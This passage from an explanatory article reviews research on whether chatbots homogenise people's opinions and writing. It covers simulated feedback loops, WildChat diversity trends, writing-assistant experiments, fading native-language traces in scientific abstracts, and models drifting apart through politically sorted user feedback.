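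They then simulated the process with 100 artificial people played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the artificial people revised their views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions ended up bunched near one extreme. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. An authority that simply averaged opinions would have kept the group near the middle, so the shift probably reflects how GPT-4.1 Nano summarises or revises opinions, which makes it weak evidence about people.

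The evidence from real users comes from WildChat. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and measured diversity by how far apart two random concepts tended to be. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Over about a year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. However, the trend turned downwards on each of the three dates they could test when WildChat switched to a newer version of one of these models. The researchers argue that other influences usually change smoothly and would not produce sudden turns on those dates.

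A further analysis compared messages from the most active 1% of users with the same users' earlier messages. All six measures of diversity pointed to a loss after new versions arrived, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not one of them (*p* = 0.07).

A new version of a chatbot can change what people write without any feedback loop, for example by being better at some tasks, refusing more requests or asking different follow-up questions. To show a loop, researchers would need to know that the new version had been trained on text from people whom earlier versions had influenced, but OpenAI doesn't publish its training data. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't certain why diversity fell.

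Changes in who uses a chatbot, and for what, could also affect the overall trends. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Bing Copilot's users changed considerably as a group during six months of 2024, mainly because new users behaved differently from earlier ones. Individual users changed only about a third as much. In WildChat, the share of conversations in which users asked for a piece of text rose from 23% to 55% between early 2023 and September 2024, while simple factual queries fell from 32% to 17%.

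Comparing users with themselves over time largely removes the effect of newcomers, but not the effect of people bringing new tasks to the chatbot. The comparison is also imperfect because WildChat identifies users by internet address, which several people may share. And someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion hasn't necessarily changed their beliefs.

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the study. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own users. A company could, for instance, give a new version of its chatbot to a random half of its users and survey both halves about their beliefs. Researchers outside the companies could use a browser extension that alters the chatbot's replies for some participants.

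### One source that never changes

A chatbot could be influential even without retraining because it talks to so many people. People mostly talk to a limited circle, while millions of users talk to the same few models. Yakura and colleagues call this a hub-and-spoke pattern and compare it to early broadcasting. In their simulation of this pattern, a word spread from one constant source even to people who had no contact with that source.

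At the start of the simulation, about 10% of the speakers prefer the word. A speaker usually copies one of about six neighbours, but in 0.5% of steps makes a new choice without copying anyone, with a 10% chance of picking the word. These independent choices keep the population from settling permanently on one word. The hub counts as one extra neighbour for the speakers in contact with it.

Those speakers therefore copy the hub only about one time in seven, but the hub never stops using the word. A rough calculation from these rules, ignoring who lives near whom, suggests that a hub in contact with 10% of speakers would spread the word to about three-quarters of the population. If speakers chose afresh ten times as often, it would reach only about 30%. The size of the effect depends heavily on the strength of people's old habits, which the researchers assumed rather than measured.

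A real chatbot changes more readily than the simulated hub. It often repeats the user's own words, and its developer eventually replaces it with a model that has different preferences. The simulation therefore best fits words that the chatbot, rather than the user, introduces, and only until that model is replaced.

### Is writing becoming more alike?

Experiments with writing assistants give the clearest evidence of a default voice. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, and wrote an email asking for leave. About half had an assistant that suggested up to ten words at a time. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without the assistant and 0.54 with it, on a measure that scores identical texts as 1.

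The assistant also made it harder for a classifier to identify a writer's country. The classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 84% across all four tasks, and from 83% to 60% on the emails. The emails had no festivals or dishes to reveal the writer's country, so the assistant seems to have changed style as well as subject matter, though the email test used far fewer texts.

Indian writers moved more towards Americans' usual style than Americans did towards theirs, though both shifts were small. An Indian participant writing without the assistant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while a participant with the assistant wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". The assistant's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Three Indian participants with the assistant wrote about sushi, and none without it did. But the assistant supplied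 about half the text in Indian participants' essays, so the experiment shows how its suggestions affected those essays, not whether the writers' own style changed.

Using models from different companies may not restore much variety. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. While the students' own revisions were small and went in different directions, the models' larger revisions all moved the essays in a similar direction, towards a kind of text none of the students had written.

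Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a chatbot could change the writer's argument. One student wrote that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among people who relied heavily on a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it, so people without a strong opinion may have relied on it more.

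Some of the convergence in published writing is older than ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained models to predict which of eight native-language groups researchers belonged to from the abstracts of their English papers. The better model was right 73% of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of that decline had already appeared in papers from 2016 to 2022, when machine translation improved. The later decline was not statistically significant, though 400 papers per period may be too few to detect a modest one.

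Traces of Japanese and Korean clearly faded, while those of Chinese and French did not follow the general decline. British English also became harder to recognise because the models increasingly misclassified it as American English. When recent language models rewrote the abstracts, classification accuracy fell by more than it had over the whole period, so heavier use of chatbots could speed up the trend.

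*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that a loop will reinforce this uniformity, as people absorb the common patterns that models tend to produce and use them in their own writing. That is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from texts written with AI help. *Technohybridism* (2026) notes that the studies usually cover single sessions or limited samples. To detect a loop, researchers would have to follow the same writers across several generations of models and collect samples that they wrote without help.

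### What works against the loops

Habit is one obstacle to convergence. Over six months, individual Copilot users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, and Hicke and Tomlinson describe users' habits as "overwhelmingly sticky". People also avoid phrasing they associate with chatbots, as the decline of "delve" suggests, but they can avoid only the habits they recognise, and few would notice, for example, that an assistant had left the goddess out of a description of Diwali.

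Developers can also break a loop by changing the model. If a new version no longer favours a word, it stops spreading that word, though it may favour others instead. This makes one set of words less likely to dominate permanently, but it doesn't restore variety if everyone moves on to the next set together.

Competition between models could preserve some differences or even create new ones. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Democrats were more likely to choose Claude and Republicans to choose Grok. If each model then learns from its own users, the models could drift apart and attract still more divided audiences.

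To test whether feedback can have this effect, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on artificial preferences based on opinion surveys. One copy's audience was 90% Democrats, and the other's was 90% Republicans. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. On average, the differences matched the politics of each audience. The 90% split was deliberately extreme, and the researchers didn't test whether people would notice the differences and switch models because of them.

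In a smaller test, training both copies on feedback from the whole population cut their disagreement from 32% to 4%. But Törnberg and colleagues point out that someone must then decide whose preferences count and how to treat minorities. A company that pools feedback to keep political groups from drifting apart may also give everyone the same default voice.
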